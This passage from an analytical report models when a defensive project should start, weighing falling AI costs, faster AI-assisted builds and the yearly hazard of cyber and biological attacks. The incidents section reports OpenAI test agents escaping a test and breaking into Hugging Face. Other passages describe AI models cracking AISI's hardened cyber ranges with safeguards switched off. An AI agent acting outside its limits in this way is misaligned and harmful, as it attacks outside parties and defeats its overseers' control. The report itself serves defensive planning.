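Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task directly but could not tell whether it rose or fell. His three series gave yearly log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval included zero. The main difficulty was that he had to apply token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to all earlier months. He withdrew an earlier version's per-task result for this reason. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so he could not test their 13-fold figure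 either.

The cost of answering a fixed test question has clearly fallen. There is much less evidence that the cost has fallen for long jobs in which a model works through a codebase over many steps.

### Keeping up with the best model

These rates describe work that stays the same. If a defense has to match the newest attackers, the team may need the best available model each year, which has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark with the record-setting model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Each token became cheaper, but newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. In the start rule, g for such a project would be −1.1 to −2.9, so waiting would add to its cost.

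Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* attributes part of this increase to harder tasks, which often need more steps whatever the model. Higher spending explains only part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores on GPQA Diamond improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost. On SWE-bench Verified the difference was only 12%, though that figure is based on few models.

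A hardening project probably contains both kinds of work. Repairing a fixed list of known flaws gets cheaper with time, but searching for whatever flaws the latest model can find may not, because the standard rises with every release. A team should estimate g separately for each.

### Could prices rise?

The argument for rising prices is that companies will pay much more for an hour on a chip if a better model running on it can do an hour of an engineer's work in a few minutes. Chip factories and data centers take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand would mostly push up the price. Small, old models would also cost more to run, because they use the same chips.

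There are signs of a shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Ownership is also concentrated, with five large cloud companies holding over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Zhu's index did not fall in early 2026, which would fit a shortage, though seven months without an important cheap release could also explain this.

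Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that Gartner, a business research company, expects the computing cost of processes run by AI agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models. Agents make many requests to complete one task. The forecast covers total use per process, though, and the processes may be doing more work by then than they do today.

Other evidence suggests that AI work is getting cheaper. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity, because newer hardware is better suited to running agents.

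Better algorithms also help offset scarcity. If they cut the computing needed for a fixed job threefold a year, the job still gets about a third cheaper each year when the price of computing time doubles annually. The price of computing time would have to triple every year to keep the job from getting cheaper. A shortage could cause that for a year or so, but supply is growing so fast that the price is unlikely to keep tripling for several years. Scarcity therefore justifies using a lower g, but it is unlikely to make a fixed job more expensive for long.

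Even a price rise that lasts only a few months can affect when to start. If it comes during an attack, when thousands of organizations want the same models to repair their systems, a team that waited for lower prices will be buying when prices are high. The start rule leaves out this risk because it is based on a smooth fall in prices.

### The price without privileged access

A team outside the developers' partner programs pays the public list price. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The code review that costs $100 at Mythos Preview's price would cost $16 at this price. Opus 5.5 may not find the same flaws, however, so these prices don't establish a sixfold fall in the cost of the same review.

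Ordinary customers can get some discounts, such as for repeated text or for work that can wait in a queue. Large buyers negotiate further discounts that Zhu's data do not include. If those discounts have grown, prices have fallen faster for big companies than for small teams.

When a developer restricts its strongest model to selected partners, other teams cannot buy that capability at any price. The date when that model or an equally good one goes on general sale matters more to them than the average yearly rate at which prices fall.

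A team can also measure its own g by running a fixed sample of repairs every few months on the cheapest available model that passes its checks, and recording the AI cost per accepted repair. If that cost falls from $4 to $3 in three months, g is 4 · ln(4/3), or about 1.15. One quarter gives a noisy estimate because prices move in steps, but the sample at least contains the work the team intends to buy.

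### When AI does only part of the work

All of these rates apply to AI labor, and most projects also pay people. Let a be the share of today's cost that goes to AI labor or to work that AI could take over now. If the price of AI labor falls at rate g and other costs stay the same, the project costs

C(s) = C · [a · exp(−gs) + (1 − a)]

after a wait of s years. The cost of the whole project then declines at the rate

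a · g · exp(−gs) / [a · exp(−gs) + (1 − a)]

At the start (s = 0), the effective rate of cost decline is a · g, the AI share of the budget times the rate at which AI prices fall. IFP's rewriting program budgets about 70% for expert staff, so its AI share is about 0.3. If AI prices fall tenfold each year, g is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the effective rate is 0.3 × 2.3, or about 0.7 per year.

Even that rate does not last, because AI soon becomes a small fraction of the total cost. The rate drops to about 0.27 after six months and 0.09 after a year. With an AI share of 0.3, the $10 million illustrative project would cost $7.3 million after one year instead of $1 million. Waiting for further price falls could save at most another $0.3 million.

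The lower rate can change the decision. At a = 0.3, waiting saves the illustrative team about $8.4 million a year at first but loses $18.6 million a year in protection, so the team should start at once instead of waiting six weeks.

The share a has to be measured by spending, not by number of tasks. If AI does 80% of the tasks but the remaining 20% take 70% of the money, a is only 0.3. Rising pay for specialists lowers the effective rate further. If their pay rises at a continuous yearly rate w, the initial rate is a · g − (1 − a) · w. With a at 0.3, ordinary pay growth of 3% a year lowers the rate by only 0.02. If a surge in AI-written patches made expert reviewers scarce and their pay rose 20% a year, the rate would fall by 0.14.

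The share of the work that AI can do can also grow while the team waits. If after a year a new model could do half of the human work in the example at a tenth of its cost, the project would cost about $4.2 million instead of $7.3 million. That saving is larger than the one from a year of falling token prices, but it depends on AI learning to do work that still needs people today.

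## How much sooner will stronger AI finish the same project?

The start rule holds the build time D constant, so each week of waiting means one less week of protection. But better AI may also speed up the work. A team that starts a month late might then finish only a week late, or even finish earlier than if it had started immediately.

### When a later start finishes first

Let k be the continuous yearly rate at which the build time shrinks. A project that takes D years if it starts today takes D · exp(−ks) years if it starts s years from now. At k = 0.69 the build time halves every year, and at k = 2.08 it halves every four months.

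Suppose the team has to finish with the tools it had at the start. The defense is then ready at time

s + D · exp(−ks)

Delaying the start by one week shortens the build by about kD weeks, so waiting brings an earlier finish only if kD is greater than 1. In that case, waiting ln(kD)/k years gives the earliest finish, and the build then takes 1/k years.

If a project takes 12 months when started today and its build time halves with every four months of waiting, kD is about 2.08. A team that starts today finishes at month 12. If it waits about four months, the build takes just under six months and the team finishes at month 10. Waiting longer loses some of that gain. If the team starts at month 8, the build takes three months and it finishes at month 11.

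The idea comes from the "wait calculation" for interstellar travel, in which a fast ship launched decades from now overtakes a slow one launched today. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* describes this calculation.

A reader of that essay commented that the comparison fails because travelers who have left cannot fit the new engine, while an AI project can adopt a new model midway and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. If changing tools takes no time and the early work stays usable, a team that starts now finishes no later than one that waits, because it always has access to the same tools and already has some work done. It finishes after ln(1 + kD)/k years, which is about 6.5 months for the 12-month project.

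If the same team waited three months and then switched tools as they improved, it would finish at month 7.6, only about five weeks later than if it had started immediately. The difference is less than three months because progress is slowest in the first months.

A week's delay therefore loses less protection when the build time is shrinking. To account for this in the start rule, the team should multiply the right side, the value of the protection lost, by the fraction of a week that one week's delay adds to the finish date. If the team keeps the same tools throughout the project, that fraction is 1 − kD, where D is the build time on the start date. If it switches to better tools as they arrive, the fraction is 1/(1 + kD) for a team deciding today.

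If the build time in the illustrative example, now six months, halves every year and the team must keep the tools it starts with, the protection lost by waiting falls from $18.6 million a year to about $12.1 million. The best wait grows from six weeks to about 14, or about 12 if the team can switch tools. Without switching, starting on the best date is still worth only about $1.5 million more than starting today, just over 1% of the project's value.

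### A time horizon is not a speed

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that time horizons have recently doubled about every 129 days, compared with about every seven months over the longer run.

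The horizon measures which tasks a model can complete, not how quickly it completes them. A model with a 16-hour horizon may take just as long over a one-hour repair as a model with an eight-hour horizon. It also fails half of the tasks at its limit, and someone has to identify the failures. It would therefore be a mistake to set k at about 2 just because the horizon doubles every 129 days, which is close to the four-month halving in the 12-month example.

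A longer horizon shortens a project mainly by moving work from people to AI. Suppose a project would take people 12 months, and AI can do 60% of the work in a tenth of the time. If doubling the horizon raises that share to 70%, the build time falls from about 5.5 months to 4.4. In this example, the doubling cuts the build time by about a fifth rather than half.

Forecasts can also underestimate the speedup. Once AI can do nearly all of a job, each further task it takes over removes a large part of the work left for humans, so the build time can fall sharply with a single model release.

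### What developers produced with AI

Ideally, a team would estimate k by timing the same project with each year's tools. Nobody appears to have done this on a large scale, but there are good data on the increase in developers' output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

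If build times had shrunk in the same proportion, k would be about 0.65, meaning that build times would halve roughly every 13 months. With fixed tools, waiting to start would then make a project finish earlier only if it would take longer than about 18 months today.

Even 0.65 is probably too high. The 2.09-fold figure includes the effects of everything that changed at the company, not just AI use. When He et al. compared developers who took up AI with coworkers whose use did not change in the same months, their main estimate of the increase was 1.46-fold. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so He et al. regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Taking up AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories, but by 12% in those created before 2022, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. A team hardening widely used libraries will often be working on old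 code.

Some of the gain also came from practice. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and roughly doubled after nine months. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of new models released during those months. The distinction matters for deciding when to start, because waiting gives a team better models but not practice. In an example from One Useful Thing about teaching games, AI replaced much of the custom software that a team had spent years on, but the team could not have built the AI versions without that experience.

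Developers can also produce more pull requests a month without finishing any particular one sooner. After the 2025 announcement, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both code changes and finished releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, saved 180% more code changes. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and finished releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

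Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work at each later stage, such as review and release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and that human work at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If X is the AI output, H the human effort and both have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), the output of one stage is

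Y = [½ · X^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

When AI output X and human effort H both equal 1, doubling X raises total output by 21%. Even an unlimited X would raise it by only 26%, because human effort would then limit the total.

Even if developers had gained the whole 30% in a single year, k would be about 0.26, and only projects of nearly four years or more would finish sooner by waiting for faster tools. One weakness of this calculation is that a release may contain more work than before. The data also cover mostly public code and barely measure its quality. But unfinished code doesn't protect anyone, so for a defensive project the number of finished releases is a better guide than the number of code changes.

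Earlier randomized trials support the direction of these results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials with 4,867 developers and reports that code-completion tools increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The tools tested are now several generations old.

### A year's work in 11 days

One recent project went far faster than these averages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of the language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of an unreleased Anthropic model worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

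Going from a year to 11 days is a 33-fold speed-up, but the year is Sumner's guess about a project nobody would have attempted by hand. He also works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.

The conditions were unusually good because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and an existing test suite with more than a million checks could run on either version. Each failed check gave the AI a specific problem to fix. Most defensive projects have neither a complete specification nor such thorough tests, though IFP's plan to translate open-source code into Rust would have the specification and sometimes the tests.

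Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) that the tests missed, all since fixed. About 4% of the new code is also in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust does not enforce all of its memory protections.

To judge how far the result might carry over, Africa suggests that AI takes over a research task sooner when the output is easy to check, the task is well specified, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful, and few fields have to be combined. The Bun port did well on all of these. Africa predicted that AI would take over nearly all work of that kind in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. For turning a vague worry into a precise question, Africa forecast perhaps a twofold improvement and no sudden change within 18 months. These are one researcher's forecasts, and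 Africa found little measured evidence about the second kind of work.

For ordinary software work, a k of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 best fits the company and GitHub data. At those rates, a team that keeps the same tools throughout a 12-month project would finish soonest by starting now. Much higher values are plausible for translation and other work that can be checked automatically, but a team should test such a value on a small part of the job before relying on it.

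### The advice to delay engineering-heavy research

In early 2025, a researcher in technical AI safety decided not to start any larger project without a clear reason to do it now. AI was getting better at writing research code much faster than at coming up with ideas, so projects that needed a lot of engineering would soon be far easier. The researcher suggested assuming that coding time halves every year. Under that assumption, a project would need only a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so anyone planning one should explain why it has to happen this year.

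That assumption corresponds to k = 0.69, at the top of the range above. Under it, delaying a project makes it finish sooner only if the coding takes more than about 17 months. A project with a year of coding would finish at month 12 if it started now and at month 27 if it started in two years. The delay saves nine months of work but postpones the result by 15 months. That can be worthwhile for a researcher with more ideas than time, but like the argument from falling prices, it is an argument about saving labor and gives no reason to expect earlier protection.

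The researcher applied the test to papers from 2024 and judged half of them mistimed. One described a contest in which teams attacked and defended language models. Its findings depended on models that were soon out of date, and the researcher thought the same study would be cheaper and more relevant in 2026. Another, on checking whether AI forecasts are consistent, ran to 56 pages when a quick 15-page version might have been enough. The researcher considered a paper that showed how to extract part of a commercial model well timed because it exposed a security weakness. These are one person's judgments of a handful of papers, and the researcher also valued the skills gained from writing them.

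The post also lists work that should not wait:

- security research that loses value with delay, such as finding vulnerabilities before attackers do
- research that removes an obstacle for people already working on a problem
- projects that teach the researcher lasting skills
- evidence about current AI systems that can inform a debate already under way
- demonstrations meant to draw other researchers into a new area

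Hardening software clearly falls under the first item. The last two need time for ideas to spread, so the researcher recommended them only to people who could realistically reach the right audience.

*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* likewise suggests that some engineering-heavy safety projects could wait until AI agents can carry out detailed plans, but favors building the systems for automated research early. It quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In a scenario he calls quite optimistic, one year with AI that triples the pace of work and another with AI that makes it ten times faster would add about six years' worth of progress. This estimate already halves the benefit to account for delays in adopting AI and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. A team that prepares early might lose less than half of the benefit.

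### Parts that stay the same length

Many defensive projects include stages that better AI does not shorten much. A vaccine trial has to run long enough to show whether volunteers stay healthy. A public agency may have to invite bids before it buys screening equipment, and a regulator reviews applications on its own timetable. AI can help design the trial or prepare the application, but the volunteers still have to be observed for months.

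Let A be the part of the build time that AI speeds up and F the part that stays fixed, so that D = A + F. With fixed tools, the defense is ready at s + A · exp(−ks) + F. Starting later can then finish the project sooner only if kA is greater than 1, however large F is.

The table applies this to the 12-month project and still makes the optimistic assumption that the time needed for the AI part halves every four months. The fixed work comes last.

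| Months of fixed work | Best start with fixed tools | Finish with fixed tools | Finish if the team starts now and switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 4.2 | Month 10.0 | Month 6.5 |
| 3 | Month 2.6 | Month 11.3 | Month 8.4 |
| 6 | Month 0.2 | Month 12.0 | Month 10.1 |
| 9 | Now | Month 12.0 | Month 11.4 |

If the project includes three months of fixed work, waiting for the best time to start brings the finish forward by about three weeks instead of two months. With six months of fixed work, even the best-timed wait saves almost no time.

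### Checking what AI has built

Human checking is a fixed stage only if people require it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%.

The company did not later undo a larger share of its changes, so quality did not collapse. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, so that measure would not capture it. This matters for a defensive project because an attacker needs only one flaw that the reviewers missed.

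The same shift is visible elsewhere. In popular public repositories, 61% of pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though maintainers may have read some without commenting. In the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of counting every change equally. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

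A team can therefore finish the build sooner by checking less, but the defense may then prevent a smaller fraction of the loss (q). If hurried checking lowered q from 50% to 45% in the illustrative example, the project would lose a tenth of its expected benefit, about $12 million. That is more than twice what it would gain by finishing three months earlier.

### From finished code to protection in use

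Bun also shows that the last stages can take much longer than the coding. The Rust version passed its tests and became part of the main code on 14 May 2026, but the first stable release came on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). Those 14 weeks included security reviews and repairs, but also work on many unrelated features, so the translation alone might have been ready sooner. One large user, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to the Rust version in June. Still, the translation took only 11 of the 109 days from the start of work to the stable release, so even an AI that finished it instantly would have shortened that time by only about a tenth.

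If users take a long time to adopt a defense, the team may have no time to wait before building it. Suppose the threat will arrive in two years and users need 18 months to install a finished defense. The team then has to finish building by month 6. If the build takes six months at today's speed, the team has to start now, whereas with immediate adoption it could wait 18 months. Even if future AI could do the whole build in a day, the team could not wait more than six months.

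The 12-month project would finish too late to protect every user in time, even under the optimistic assumptions. If its team starts now and switches tools as they improve, it finishes at month 6.5, and the last users install the defense two weeks after the threat arrives. With fixed tools and the best-timed start, the last users install it four months after the threat arrives. Because adoption is gradual, early users would still have protection in time. If installations were spread evenly over the 18 months, the average user would install the defense nine months after the project finished.

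The threat's arrival date is uncertain, and two years may be only the average, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year. In that case, if the build takes six months and adoption takes another 18, there is a 63% chance that the threat arrives before adoption is complete. Eliminating the build time would lower that chance to 53%, and halving the adoption period instead would lower it to 46%. This team would therefore gain more from helping users install the defense quickly than from waiting for an AI that builds it faster.

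## How likely is the threat to arrive in a given year?

Experts usually give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, but the start rule needs a yearly rate. If the threat has a probability P of arriving within n years, and the rate is constant over that time, the hazard rate is

λ = −ln(1 − P)/n

A 30% chance over three years means a rate of about 0.12 a year. Dividing 30% by three gives 0.10, which is close. Dividing is much less accurate for likelier events. A 90% chance over three years means a rate of about 0.77 a year, but dividing gives 0.30.

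In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Ransomware locks a victim's systems or data until the victim pays. The NCSC uses such phrases for fixed ranges of probability. If "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, the rate is 0.75 to 1.1 a year if "by 2028" means by the end of that year, and 1.4 to 2.0 if it means by the start.

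Those rates are far above the 0.1 in the illustrative example, but they describe a different event. A single attack anywhere in the country's infrastructure would fulfill the NCSC's forecast, while the example concerns a wave of attacks on the code the team would repair. If one in ten infrastructure attacks came through that code and caused the loss the project could prevent, the team would use a tenth of the NCSC's rate, or about 0.07 to 0.2. A team should therefore define the event before looking for a probability.

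The absence of past attacks is weak evidence about a new threat. Even if attacks arrived at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. And for most of the past ten years, no AI model could have carried out such an attack.

### Three steps to harm

The rate is easier to estimate in parts. First, a model has to become capable of causing the harm. Second, it has to either reach people who would misuse it or act outside the limits its developer set. Third, the misuse or unintended action has to cause the loss the project is meant to prevent.

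Once attackers can get a capable model, the hazard rate is roughly the number of serious attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the chance that a success causes the kind of loss the team is worried about. Suppose attackers make five serious attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and one success in five causes such a loss. The rate is then 5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year. If a newly released model tripled the number of attempts and doubled their chance of success, the rate would rise to 0.6 a year.

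Rates for separate causes add together. In this invented example, if AI agents acting outside their limits also caused the same loss at a rate of 0.02 a year, the total rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.12 a year.

| Evidence | Step it informs | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on timed tasks and simulated networks | Capability | Performance against human defenders |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Capability, with a person doing the work | Results with newer models |
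| Lag between closed and open-weight models | Spread | How many people would misuse them |
| Incidents with AI agents | Action outside limits | How often such incidents happen |
| Counts and costs of attacks | Harm | How much the attackers depended on AI |

### What AI can do in cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons for security tasks at an 80% success rate, while METR uses 50%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

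This test is nearly too easy to measure the newest models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

The hazard rate may not grow at the same rate as task length. If it also doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. But more capable models raise the hazard only where a lack of skill or labor was holding attackers back. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods, such as known flaws and stolen passwords. Better models may change the rate of those attacks less than that of attacks that need rare expertise.

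Simulated company networks are a harder test. AISI's first, The Last Ones, has few defenses and would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a better-protected test network, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

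The conditions favored the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The NCSC warned that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But it added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

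A team should therefore not assume that every attempt on a real network would succeed, but it can treat the first step as complete for attacks on networks that nobody actively defends. AISI's prediction missed despite its having better access to test results than almost any defensive team will have, which is also a reason to widen any estimate of when the next capability will appear.

### The lag before open release

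A developer can monitor a closed model, restrict its users or withdraw it. The developer can do none of this once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and they can also remove its safeguards. The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one is therefore a warning period for defenders.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's shorter security tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. These figures cover only cyber capabilities, so they can't be used for biology.

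GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale in mid-November 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A six-month project started in early December would finish near the end of that window. The warning period may be shorter, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved the same UK cyber test.

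Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 a year now and will jump to 0.3 in six months, when a capable open model comes out. If the defense won't be ready for six months either, the team in the illustrative example should start now, because a year of protection will be worth about $57 million once the defense is ready, and waiting saves only $24 million a year. If the team used today's rate, it would value a year of protection at about $9.5 million and wrongly decide to wait.

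The lag could also change. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives mixed evidence. In July 2026 it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best US models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's US government counterpart.) An attacker who can keep trying needs only an occasional success, so the three-month gap may matter more than the average. However, failed attempts can reveal the attacker to an alert defender, and The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms.

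Open models also make attacks cheaper. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released about five months later. At these costs, which are based on the developers' list prices, attackers can make about 45 times as many attempts at such tasks for the same money.

### Incidents in 2026

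In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the agents' behavior, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Before 2026, people had only forecast that AI agents would escape a test and attack an outside company.

The incident shows that the second step can happen without a malicious user, but a single case can't establish how often it does. One event in one year is consistent, at the 95% level, with any constant rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because developers run more agents every year and change their safeguards after an incident. The attack differed from the event in the illustrative example because it did not cause a wave of damage through shared code.

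Other attacks caused harm more directly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. TRT Haber reports that five days after an attack in late November, millions of people in the UK still could not use many online benefits services, and the government had not named a culprit.

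"AI-assisted" can mean anything from help with writing an email to a fully automated attack. A team that wants to know how much AI has raised the hazard should count only attacks that would have been unlikely without AI. But to set the start date, the team needs the total rate of attacks, because the defense prevents the same loss whether or not the attackers use AI.

### Why biology needs a different rate

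Evidence on biological threats is harder to interpret because planning an experiment and carrying it out require different skills. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet. Someone with a workable plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

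In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of 153 novices that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them do practical laboratory work. The trial found no benefit on its main outcome, with 5.2% of those with AI succeeding, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages probably represent four and five people. With so few successes, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to AI nearly tripling it. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. However, Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help.

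A biological attack is probably much less likely than a cyberattack in a given year. AI can do most of the work of a cyberattack, get immediate feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, and try again for a few dollars. Each attempt at a biological attack takes longer and depends on a person in a laboratory. Cyberattackers also make money from ransomware, while few people would gain anything by releasing a pathogen.

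A lower rate does not by itself justify a longer wait, because a pandemic could cause a far larger loss. Suppose a biological defense costs the same $10 million as the software project and takes the same six months. The hazard rate is only 0.001 a year, but the defense would avert $20 billion in losses. With the other inputs unchanged, the best wait is about a month, slightly shorter than the six weeks in the software example.

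In practice the biological project should probably start even sooner, because AI labor is a smaller share of its budget and more of its build time is fixed.

Some rates are also easier to check than others. Cyberattacks are frequent enough that a wrong estimate should become obvious within a year or two. But a team will most likely see nothing happen for decades whether the biological hazard rate is 0.001 or 0.01. Since it can't tell which is right by waiting, it should test its start date against a wide range of rates.

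### When the hazard rises as costs fall

The illustrative example uses a constant hazard rate, so it leaves out the help that AI progress gives attackers. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, waiting today still saves about $24.5 million a year. But a defense started now would come into use in six months, when the hazard rate would be about 0.14, so delay would lose protection worth about $26 million a year instead of $18.6 million. That is more than waiting saves, so the best choice changes from waiting six weeks to starting now.

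In this example, starting now is best only if the hazard rate grows by more than about 78% a year. If the rate doubles each year, waiting six weeks loses only about $600,000, but waiting a full year loses about $24 million, compared with $8 million at a constant rate. Assuming a constant rate therefore causes only a small error in the best start date, but it greatly understates the loss from a long delay.

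Assuming a constant hazard rate causes a larger error when the project is slow. For an 18-month build, that assumption leads to an estimate that waiting loses about $16 million of protection a year, which favors a wait of around ten weeks. If the hazard rate doubles every year, the loss is about $40 million a year and the team should start at once.

This also weakens the argument that very fast AI progress is a reason to wait. If progress is twice as fast, costs fall a hundredfold and the hazard rate quadruples each year. The best wait is then about two and a half weeks, compared with almost eleven under a constant hazard rate. If progress is half as fast, costs fall about threefold and the hazard rate grows by about 40% each year, and the best choice is to start now. Across this fourfold range of speeds, the best start date changes by less than three weeks.

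The two effects can happen at different rates, though. The hazard may rise suddenly when a capable open model appears, while computing costs fall more gradually. The hazard may also fall once organizations have repaired old software and improved their monitoring, in which case a late defense would miss the most dangerous period.

### Threats that recur

Many cyberattacks recur. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, about one every four and a half days, according to Constantin. The NCSC also handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reports.

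Such counts make it much easier to estimate a rate, which is the number of events divided by the number of years. But a team should count only events that its project could prevent. A national total includes attacks that begin with a stolen password, which better code in a software library would not stop. The cost per event also matters. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from one attack in 2025.

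For a threat that recurs, the team will need the defense whether or not an attack comes first. The chance of never having to pay for it therefore no longer counts as a saving, and the team should keep waiting while

C(s) · (g + r) > qL · λ(s + D) · exp(−rD)

Here λ is the expected number of attacks a year, and qL is the loss the project averts in each attack. In the illustrative example, if λ stays at 0.1, waiting saves $23.5 million a year but gives up protection worth $19.5 million, so a short wait is still best.

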